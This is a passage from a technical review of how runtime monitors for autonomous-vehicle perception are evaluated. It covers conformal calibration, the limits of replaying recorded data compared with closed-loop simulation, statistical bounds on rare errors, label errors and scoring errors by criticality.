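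A perception monitor with the same tracker can miss an error when an object's identity number changes, because a rule that compares the object with its own past stops working. A rule that requires each number to persist would raise an alarm at every split. The 1.587 figure implies about 2,600 extra tracks in three and a half hours of driving, or one every five seconds. The resulting alarms would reveal tracking errors, but many would be false if the test covers only the detector. A tracker fed by a better detector would probably split tracks less often, since Ramdhan and colleagues used a general-purpose detector not trained specifically for driving.

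The study also shows that the results from a fixed distance limit depend on the quality of the input. When the program estimated positions and lanes from the camera alone, it reported a vehicle within 60 metres ahead in 170 of the 175 recordings that had no such event. With the same limit but using the annotations and maps, it did so in about 43.

### Limits from data and from hazard analysis

An engineer can learn a limit from recordings instead of guessing it. Fixy and the KITTI monitor by Chen, Cheng and colleagues both use limits learned this way, and their developers tested them on driving data.

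Limits learned from recordings can still flag correct output that was rare in those recordings, and an engineer still has to choose an alarm threshold. A limit on speed in metres per second can carry over to another frame rate much more easily than a limit on overlap between frames.

In hazard analysis, engineers list the situations where an error could cause harm and work out how large an error the car can tolerate in each. For instance, if the planner always stops two metres short of a pedestrian, a one-metre error in the pedestrian's position may be acceptable, but a three-metre error is not. Aslam and colleagues say they set the limits of their camera-lidar check this way, although elsewhere in the paper they attribute those limits to empirical tests. Their laboratory test used no driving data.

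Hazard analysis can set a limit based on which errors matter, but engineers would have to use recorded drives to measure how often correct output exceeds it. For example, a monitor may compare objects detected by camera and lidar, which take their readings at different moments. If the readings are 0.1 seconds apart and the car is moving at 10 metres per second, a parked car's position will differ by a metre between the two object lists, even if both detectors are perfect. Unless the monitor corrects for this, a strict safety limit will produce many false alarms.

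### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses measured errors to set a limit with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a neural network estimates how much clearance the car has beyond a required minimum. Engineers run it on 19 recordings where the true clearance is known, and at one random moment in each they note how much the network overestimated. For a 90% guarantee, they sort the 19 overestimates and take the 18th smallest, because 90% of (19 + 1) is 18. If this is 0.8 metres, the monitor subtracts 0.8 metres from every later estimate and certifies the situation as safe only if the result is zero or more.

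The 90% guarantee doesn't require an accurate network, though a poor one leads to a larger deduction. It does require the new recording to be exchangeable with the 19 old ones, as if all 20 had been drawn from the same source in random order. A change of city, season or camera can break this assumption, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to temporal-logic rules about safe driving. Once trained and calibrated, the monitor can check new combinations of a chosen set of rules without retraining. The researchers calibrated it on 1,066 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested it on 567 others, each 8.8 seconds long. The drives were real, but the monitor received small bird's-eye pictures drawn by the researchers instead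 of camera frames. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the method would handle objects that a detector misses or falsely reports.

In every case, the certified limits were valid at least 90% of the time, as promised. The researchers drew the calibration and test scenarios at random from the same part of the dataset, so the assumption that the two sets were similar was as safe as it could be. They point to other methods for data that change, but did not test them.

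The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it covers all moments together, and most moments are safe. One of the rules was broken in only 4% of moments. Hoxha and colleagues tested two versions of the monitor on it, and their figures imply the following:

| Version | Unsafe moments that it did not certify | Safe moments that it did not certify |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the worst value over the time window directly | 68% | 13% |
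| Estimates each moment and then combines them | 90% | 26% |

Both versions kept the 90% guarantee, but one certified almost a third of the unsafe moments as safe. If the car treats every uncertified moment as an alarm, this is the usual trade-off between detection rate and false alarms. To guarantee a detection rate, engineers would need enough recorded unsafe moments to calibrate on those alone.

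The cars in the test always kept enough clearance in front, but the monitor certified this less often when the rule covered more frames or the guarantee was stronger. The version that directly estimates the worst value certified it in 98.1% of moments when the rule covered two frames and in 85.5% when it covered 17. When the guarantee had to hold throughout a scenario instead of at one random moment, the share for 17 frames fell to 40.7%.

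The same calculation could set a perception monitor's limits. Engineers could measure how far the camera and lidar disagree in error-free recordings, then choose a distance limit that at most 5% of new error-free recordings should exceed. This would control false alarms on similar roads, but it would not show how many of the detector's errors the monitor catches.

### Rules about images instead of boxes

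The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares camera images with reference images instead of using bounding boxes and identity numbers. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, and similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. The engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a robot's gripper not holding an object. The monitor treats the situation as present if the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is below a threshold. It then uses temporal logic to combine these tests over time.

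The approach doesn't need a tracker, but it still depends on a threshold. In one example, the embedding distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. A rule that the gripper must stay empty fails in the last frame with a threshold of 0.409, but would pass with 0.43. An engineer can judge whether 30% overlap or two metres is reasonable, but an embedding distance of 0.409 has no everyday meaning. Kapoor and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on data, using conformal and other methods, which requires the same assumption of similar data.

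The monitor was tested on robot manipulation and navigation, not on driving data. Street scenes would be harder because one embedding describes the whole image and may hardly change when a distant pedestrian disappears. Two other monitors from 2026 that use learned representations, TRIM and the track monitor by Fertig and colleagues, were tested on nuScenes. Both still need an alarm threshold, and the track monitor also needs the tracker's identities to assemble its tracks.

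## What can replaying recorded data not establish?

Replay evaluation can show how often a monitor flags one detector's common errors on the recorded roads, but not whether its alarms would prevent or cause crashes. Public datasets are also too short to reveal rare errors. The results depend on the labels, the weight given to each error, and the scenes, detector and car used.

### The recorded car never brakes

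Suppose a monitor raises an alarm while the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the planner responds by braking at 3 metres per second squared for one second. Two seconds after the alarm, the car would be 4.5 metres behind its recorded position, and the recording has no images from that place at that moment. A van following ten metres behind would also keep its recorded speed, whatever the car did. Replay therefore cannot show whether needless braking would have caused a rear-end collision or, if the alarm was correct, whether braking would have saved a pedestrian. There are also few such cases to study, because real driving datasets contain almost no dangerous moments, according to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025).

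A higher score on recorded data does not establish that a planner will drive better. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), further training raised a planner's score on recorded data from 0.698 to 0.809. But when the planner controlled the car in simulation, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The score covered each planned path as a whole, but a car drives only the first part of a path before it plans again. A small speed error in that first part hardly changed the score, yet the car repeated it with every new plan. A monitor's false alarms could add up similarly, since each needless braking leaves the car slower when the next alarm comes.

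Scores on recorded data are a better guide for detectors. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, 2023) put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car and drove each along 36 routes in CARLA. Average precision had a correlation of 0.805 with CARLA's driving score and an absolute correlation of 0.903 with the number of collisions. When they gave nearby objects more weight, the absolute correlation with collisions rose to 0.955. Scoring a detector on logged data took about four minutes, compared with three days for testing it in the simulator.

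This is good evidence that replay can roughly rank detectors, but it has limits. With 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.805 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.93, and the 16 were really eight designs, each at two stages of training. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner. They also calculated the detection scores from logs of the same drives in which they counted collisions, so they scored each detector on the situations its own errors had led to, which a fixed dataset does not allow.

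Tests on recorded data are a worse guide to driving quality for models that turn camera images directly into driving decisions. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found only a weak correlation between errors on recorded data and driving quality, and Aich and colleagues found an even weaker one on longer and more varied routes. These models were scored on recordings of safe driving, which rarely include the situations a car gets into after a mistake. Testing a monitor connected to the brakes raises the same problem, because braking in response to its alarms would also put the car in situations that nobody recorded.

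### What a simulator adds, and what it loses

A closed-loop test can count both the crashes that alarms prevent and the needless braking they cause. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a suitable design, although the researchers used it to compare ways of running a detector. They chose 155 CARLA routes on which the car has to brake for a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and ran each with three versions of the traffic. One program steered and set the target speed without information about other road users, so only the braking controller, which acted on perception's output, could prevent a collision. They counted how often the car failed to brake when it should have, how often it braked hard for no reason, and how many runs ended in a preventable collision.

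To test a monitor, researchers could run every route twice, once with the alarm connected to the brakes and once with it disconnected. Comparing the runs would show how many collisions the alarm prevented and how many needless stops it caused. Using a simulator alone is not enough. In the deer scene by Antonante and colleagues, for example, the alarm was not connected to the brakes. *Check Your Blind Spots* also warns that its experiment describes braking behaviour and does not measure safety.

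Closed-loop tests can also show how much progress a car loses by being cautious. In *WorkIng* (2026), two planners had almost the same overall driving score in CARLA, but one completed more of its routes and the other broke fewer rules. In a replay, both would have made the same progress as the recorded car, and so would a car whose monitor stopped it too often.

The price of a closed-loop test in CARLA is less realistic sensor data. Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *Synth It Like KITTI*, measured the difference by training a lidar detector on one kind of data and testing it on the other. The scores are average precision for KITTI's "moderate" difficulty level, which requires 70% overlap between boxes:

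| Training data | Test data | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 82.9% |
| KITTI | CARLA, best simulated lidar | 76.1% |
| KITTI | CARLA, original box sizes | 43.9% |
| CARLA, best simulated lidar | KITTI | 64.3% |
| CARLA, original box sizes | KITTI | 37.3% |

For monitors, the second and third rows matter most, because a test in CARLA usually takes a detector trained on real data and runs it in a simulated town. Much of the loss in the third row comes from the size of the labelled boxes, not from the sensor. Marcus and colleagues ran the same detector on identical simulated lidar points and changed only the box size, and the score rose from 43.9% to 68.3%. CARLA's boxes are larger than those that human annotators draw around the visible points. With a strict overlap rule, an evaluator in CARLA would therefore count many correctly detected cars as errors and blame the monitor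 for not flagging them.

CARLA's standard simulated lidar also treats car windows as solid, while real laser light partly passes through them. The gap between simulated and real data depends on the sensor. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) found that detectors trained only on CARLA's simulated event camera, which records changes in brightness, performed poorly on real data. For ordinary cameras, *CARLA2Real* (2024) presents a tool that makes CARLA's images look more like real ones at 13 frames per second, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

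Researchers can avoid much of this problem by building the simulation from real drives. *Instant NuRec* (2026) presents a network that reconstructs a street in three dimensions from recorded sensor data, so that a simulated car can take a different path through it. Its developers ran each of 140 such scenes six times in closed loop, for 20 seconds per run, but they compared the results with a slower reconstruction method, not with real driving. *Apollo World* (2026) notes that reconstructed scenes can contain visual faults at new viewpoints and around inserted objects. A car that brakes or swerves after an alarm moves to new viewpoints, where these faults could cause a detector to make errors that it would not make on the road.

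For short manoeuvres, the recorded images may be good enough. Zhu and colleagues kept the original images for a few seconds at a time and updated only the car's motion to follow the planner's decisions. Training the planner this way raised its closed-loop success rate to 95.2%. A method that generated new images for every run did about as well but used 19 times the computing resources. Reusing the recorded images works while the car stays close to its recorded position, so it would suit gentle braking better than an emergency stop. Braking at 8 metres per second squared would leave the car from the first example almost 14 metres behind its recorded position after two seconds.

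### Five and a half hours of driving

The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes last 20 seconds each, or about 5.6 hours in total. Even if a monitor missed no dangerous errors in that time, its true rate of missed errors could still be quite high, because a rare event may by chance not occur in a short test.

If missed errors happen independently at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. A test with no missed errors is therefore consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any rate up to about 3/*T* per hour (the rule of three). For the 5.6 hours of nuScenes, that limit is 0.54 per hour, or about one missed error every two hours.

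| Recording without a missed error | Length | Missed errors could still be as frequent as |
|---|---|---|
| 150 nuScenes scenes, the number used to test TRIM | 50 minutes | One every 17 minutes |
| All of nuScenes | 5.6 hours | One every 1.9 hours |
| All of nuScenes and Waymo Open | 16.8 hours | One every 5.6 hours |

Claims about safety need far more data. Road deaths in the United States occur roughly once per 100 million miles. By the same rule, showing that a car does no worse would take about 300 million miles without a death. At an average speed of 30 km/h, nuScenes covers about 100 miles, or one three-millionth of that distance. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Waymo's cars have driven over 100 million miles autonomously and that Tesla has collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving. Fleets can reach the necessary distances, but the public datasets used to test monitors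 fall far short. Supervised miles are weaker evidence, because the driver may step in before an error has any consequences.

Recorded data can contain enough common errors to estimate how often a monitor detects them, but the estimate is less precise when the errors are not independent. TRIM's test contained 918 frames with a missed road user. If all 918 were independent, a measured detection rate of 80% for the monitor would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. But an object detector often misses the same object for several frames. If the misses came in runs of nine frames, there would be only about 100 independent events, and the margin would be about 8 points. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty they report covers differences between training runs but not the choice of scenes.

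Multiplying two measured rates doesn't reduce the driving needed to establish a low rate of undetected errors. If a detector makes a certain dangerous error once an hour and the monitor misses 1% of these errors, an undetected error occurs once in 100 hours. But showing that the monitor misses no more than 1% takes about 300 such errors with none missed. At one error an hour, that means 300 hours of driving, the same as establishing the combined rate directly. Researchers can save time only by searching for these errors in a larger collection of drives or by creating them, and created errors may be easier to catch.

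### When an object has no label

A replay compares perception with labels, and the labels contain errors. Kang and colleagues found objects without labels in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes they searched with Fixy. They also looked for objects that annotators had labelled in some frames but not in others, and found only one. So when annotators miss an object, they seem to miss it for as long as it is in view, and one omission can affect the score in dozens of frames.

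An unlabelled car can distort a monitor's score in four ways:

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the car | A correct alarm becomes a "false alarm" | A missed error becomes "correct silence" |
| Detector finds the car | A false alarm becomes a "correct alarm" | Correct silence becomes a "missed error" |

The bottom row arises because the evaluator finds no label for the detected car and takes it for a ghost object.

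Missing labels can distort a monitor's measured performance, as the example used earlier to define detection rate shows. In that example, 50 of the 1,000 frames contained a perception error, and the monitor flagged 40 of those and 95 error-free frames. Suppose that 20 of the 50 errors were missed cars without labels, and that the monitor flagged 16 of them. The evaluator would find only 30 errors and would count the 16 correct alarms as false. Now suppose instead that all 50 errors are labelled correctly, but that in 30 of the error-free frames the detector found a car without a label, and the monitor flagged three of those frames. The evaluator would count all 30 frames as errors, and the measured detection rate would fall from 80% (40 of 50) to 54% (43 of 80).

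| | Correct labels | 20 missed cars without labels | 30 detected cars without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 54% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 11.4% | 10% |
| Precision | 30% | 18% | 32% |

Neither the monitor nor the detector behaved differently across the three columns. Unlabelled cars lowered the monitor's measured precision by two fifths when the detector missed them, and lowered the measured detection rate by a third when the detector found them.

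Label errors matter even more for a good monitor. If 1% of frames contain an unlabelled car that the detector misses, a monitor that makes no mistakes will have a measured false alarm rate of about 1%, and no test on those labels could show that its true rate is lower.

One way to reduce this problem is to leave out every detection that matches no label. In *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray argue for doing this when scoring detectors. It removes the bottom row of the four cases, but it also removes every genuine ghost object, so it would not work for testing a monitor that is supposed to catch ghosts.

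Inspecting the frames by eye is slower but better. Researchers who check only the alarms scored as false will bias the result, since every scoring mistake they find raises the monitor's precision. They also need to check the alarms scored as correct and a sample of the frames without an alarm. A simulator does not remove the problem completely. Marcus and colleagues report that some parked vehicles in CARLA's standard towns are part of the scenery and have no boxes, so a detector that finds one may seem to have reported an object that isn't there.

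### A parked car and a pedestrian ahead

Detection rates count all errors equally, however dangerous they are, so monitors with the same rate can differ greatly in how many dangerous errors they catch. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors, 20 of them dangerous. A monitor that catches only the 80 harmless errors has a detection rate of 80%, and so does one that catches all 20 dangerous errors and 60 harmless ones.

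Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, propose weighing each error by the effort it would demand of the car. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. If the object moves at a steady speed or stands still, the formula is:

braking = closing speed² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

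A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds covers 3 metres before it starts braking. To stop before reaching a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, it must then decelerate at 100 / (2 × 7), or 7.1 metres per second squared. Kaul and colleagues class anything above 6 as an emergency. A parked car 50 metres ahead requires a deceleration of only 1.1, which they class as safe. The score for a missed object is the highest deceleration required while perception misses it.

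For a ghost object, the score is the average braking it would cause multiplied by how long it lasts, which gives the total speed the car would lose. In one nuScenes scene, a ghost stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking it would have caused never exceeded 1.6 metres per second squared, but the total speed lost would have been 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h.

Kaul and colleagues applied these scores to three perception systems on the nuScenes validation scenes. AB3DMOT, a tracker supplied by a lidar detector, and CenterPoint use lidar alone, while BEVFusion also uses cameras. The figures for cars, counted by track, were:

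| System | Missed cars | Of which critical | Ghost cars | Of which critical | Total speed lost to ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 | 4,723 m/s |

CenterPoint reported more objects that weren't there than AB3DMOT did, but these false detections would have slowed the car by a third less because they were briefer or less urgent. Across nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of errors were below the limits for a critical error. A monitor's detection rate on such data therefore mostly reflects how well it catches non-critical errors.

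Even the critical errors are mostly harmless. Kaul and colleagues count an error as critical only if the car and the object could collide within five seconds, allowing for moderate acceleration, braking and swerving by both. This test ignores lanes, so it includes oncoming cars on the far side of the road. About 90% of the critical missed cars in nuScenes were outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter test, which assumes a single path for each vehicle, reduced critical misses across the three systems from 2,946 to 47, but it could overlook a collision that begins with a sudden turn.

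The scores also depend on the matching rule. If the limit is two metres, a car reported 2.1 metres from its true position counts as missed, and the error may get a high score even though a planner could have coped with it. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which errors to examine, and say that they can't replace closed-loop tests. They have not applied the scores to a monitor, but anyone who has a monitor's alarms on nuScenes could easily do so by counting the share of critical errors it flagged.

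Badithela and colleagues calculate how likely detection errors are to make the car break a rule. In their example, a car approaches a crosswalk and must stop if a pedestrian is there and must not stop otherwise. They ran PointPillars on 6,019 lidar frames from nuScenes and counted how often it reported each class correctly at each distance. Within 10 metres, it reported 1,849 of 2,907 pedestrians correctly, called 56 something else and missed 1,002. They used these proportions as probabilities in a model of the drive. At each step, the probabilities determine what the detector reports, and the controller changes the car's speed in response. A program then adds up the probabilities of all the drives in which the car obeys the rule.

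The calculation shows why a higher detection rate is not always safer. A detector tuned to miss fewer pedestrians also reports more pedestrians where there are none, which makes the car stop when it shouldn't. Counting each person in a group separately can also make the system seem worse than it is. If three people stand together, detecting one of them is enough to make the car stop, even if the detector misses the other two.

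Badithela and colleagues concede that the resulting probabilities are far below the levels often expected in this field, which allow one failure in a million to one in a billion. Their model is also simplified, with no tracker, a stationary pedestrian and an independent error at each step. A detector that misses 34% of pedestrians will miss the same person five times in a row in about 0.5% of cases if its errors are independent, but in 34% of cases if it misses the same people every time. Recordings could show which is closer to the truth, but the table of counts omits this information.

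The method can also derive a requirement for perception from one for the whole car. In one example, the car has to obey the rule with a probability of 89% when it starts one unit of distance from a pedestrian on the crosswalk, which requires the detector to recognise about 96% of pedestrians there. This could give monitors a target that detection rates alone do not provide. If the detector recognised only 80%, a monitor that stopped the car at every alarm would have to catch about four fifths of the pedestrians the detector missed. The calculation would also need a limit on false alarms, since each one would stop the car unnecessarily.

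### Chosen scenes, reused data and different cars

The people who build a dataset choose its scenes. Caesar and colleagues picked the nuScenes scenes by hand, looking for dense traffic, rare objects or unusual manoeuvres. This makes the dataset more useful for finding errors, but the share of frames with an error may be higher than on an ordinary drive, so a monitor's precision on nuScenes could be higher than it would be on that drive.

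Researchers reuse the same scenes. The pedestrian study by Badithela and colleagues and the severity scores of Kaul and colleagues both use the nuScenes validation scenes. TRIM's test set has 6,019 frames, the same number as the nuScenes validation set. Even if all three agreed about a detector's weaknesses, that would be poor evidence about roads outside Boston and Singapore, where nuScenes was recorded.

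Choosing a threshold or a version of the monitor on the test data makes the result too favourable. Suppose seven versions are equally good, and chance alone moves each measured AUROC up or down by about 0.01. If these changes are independent, the highest of the seven scores will be about 0.014 above the true value on average. That is nearly as large as the 0.018 that TRIM gained from using four frames instead of one. Researchers can avoid this by choosing every setting on one dataset and reporting results on another, which would also test the monitor in a new place.

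Changing the detector can make a bigger difference than either. Many tests of rules and consistency checks used SqueezeDet, SSD or early versions of YOLO. In the severity study, BEVFusion reported less than a tenth as many ghost cars as AB3DMOT but missed 19% more real ones. If a monitor flagged 80% of ghost tracks and also raised 10,000 false alarms, 74% of its alarms would be correct with AB3DMOT's ghosts, but only 22% would be correct for the same monitor with BEVFusion's. Yatbaz and colleagues list the use of one dataset and one detector among the limitations of their test.

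A new car can change the detector's errors just as much. Zhu and colleagues ran a published camera detector on a vehicle with five cameras in different positions from those on the original car. The detector's average precision for vehicles was 0.041 out of 1, even though they had given it the cameras' correct positions and angles. They raised this to 0.420, without retraining or new labels, by correcting assumptions it had learned from the original car, such as the height of the cameras and the time between frames. A monitor tuned to the detector's errors on the original car would have had to catch almost entirely different ones on the new car.

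The time between frames can directly cause a monitor to make errors. If a detector's boxes shift by 10 centimetres from frame to frame, a parked car appears to move at 0.2 metres per second at two frames per second, and at 1 metre per second at ten frames per second. Zhu and colleagues found this effect in a detector that estimates speed from changes in position, and fixed it by comparing frames separated by the original interval. A monitor that checks objects' speeds could do the same.

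*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes an industry shift towards cars that have no separate object list and use one model to plan the path and possibly explain it in writing. Using Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 in streets reconstructed from real drives, the researchers studied a monitor that checks whether the path matches the explanation. People first judged 100 sound explanations and their paths. Of the 26 paths that did not match their explanations, seven were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did.

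If every mismatch had raised an alarm, there would have been alarms for seven of the nine unsafe paths (a detection rate of 78%) and 19 of the 91 safe ones (a false alarm rate of 21%). These figures come from human judgements, and the automatic monitor's results sometimes differed. But Yu and colleagues compared alarms with unsafe plans instead of wrongly placed boxes, which brings the score closer to what matters on the road. Tests of object-list monitors could do the same by recording, for each alarm, whether the planner's path would have been unsafe without it.
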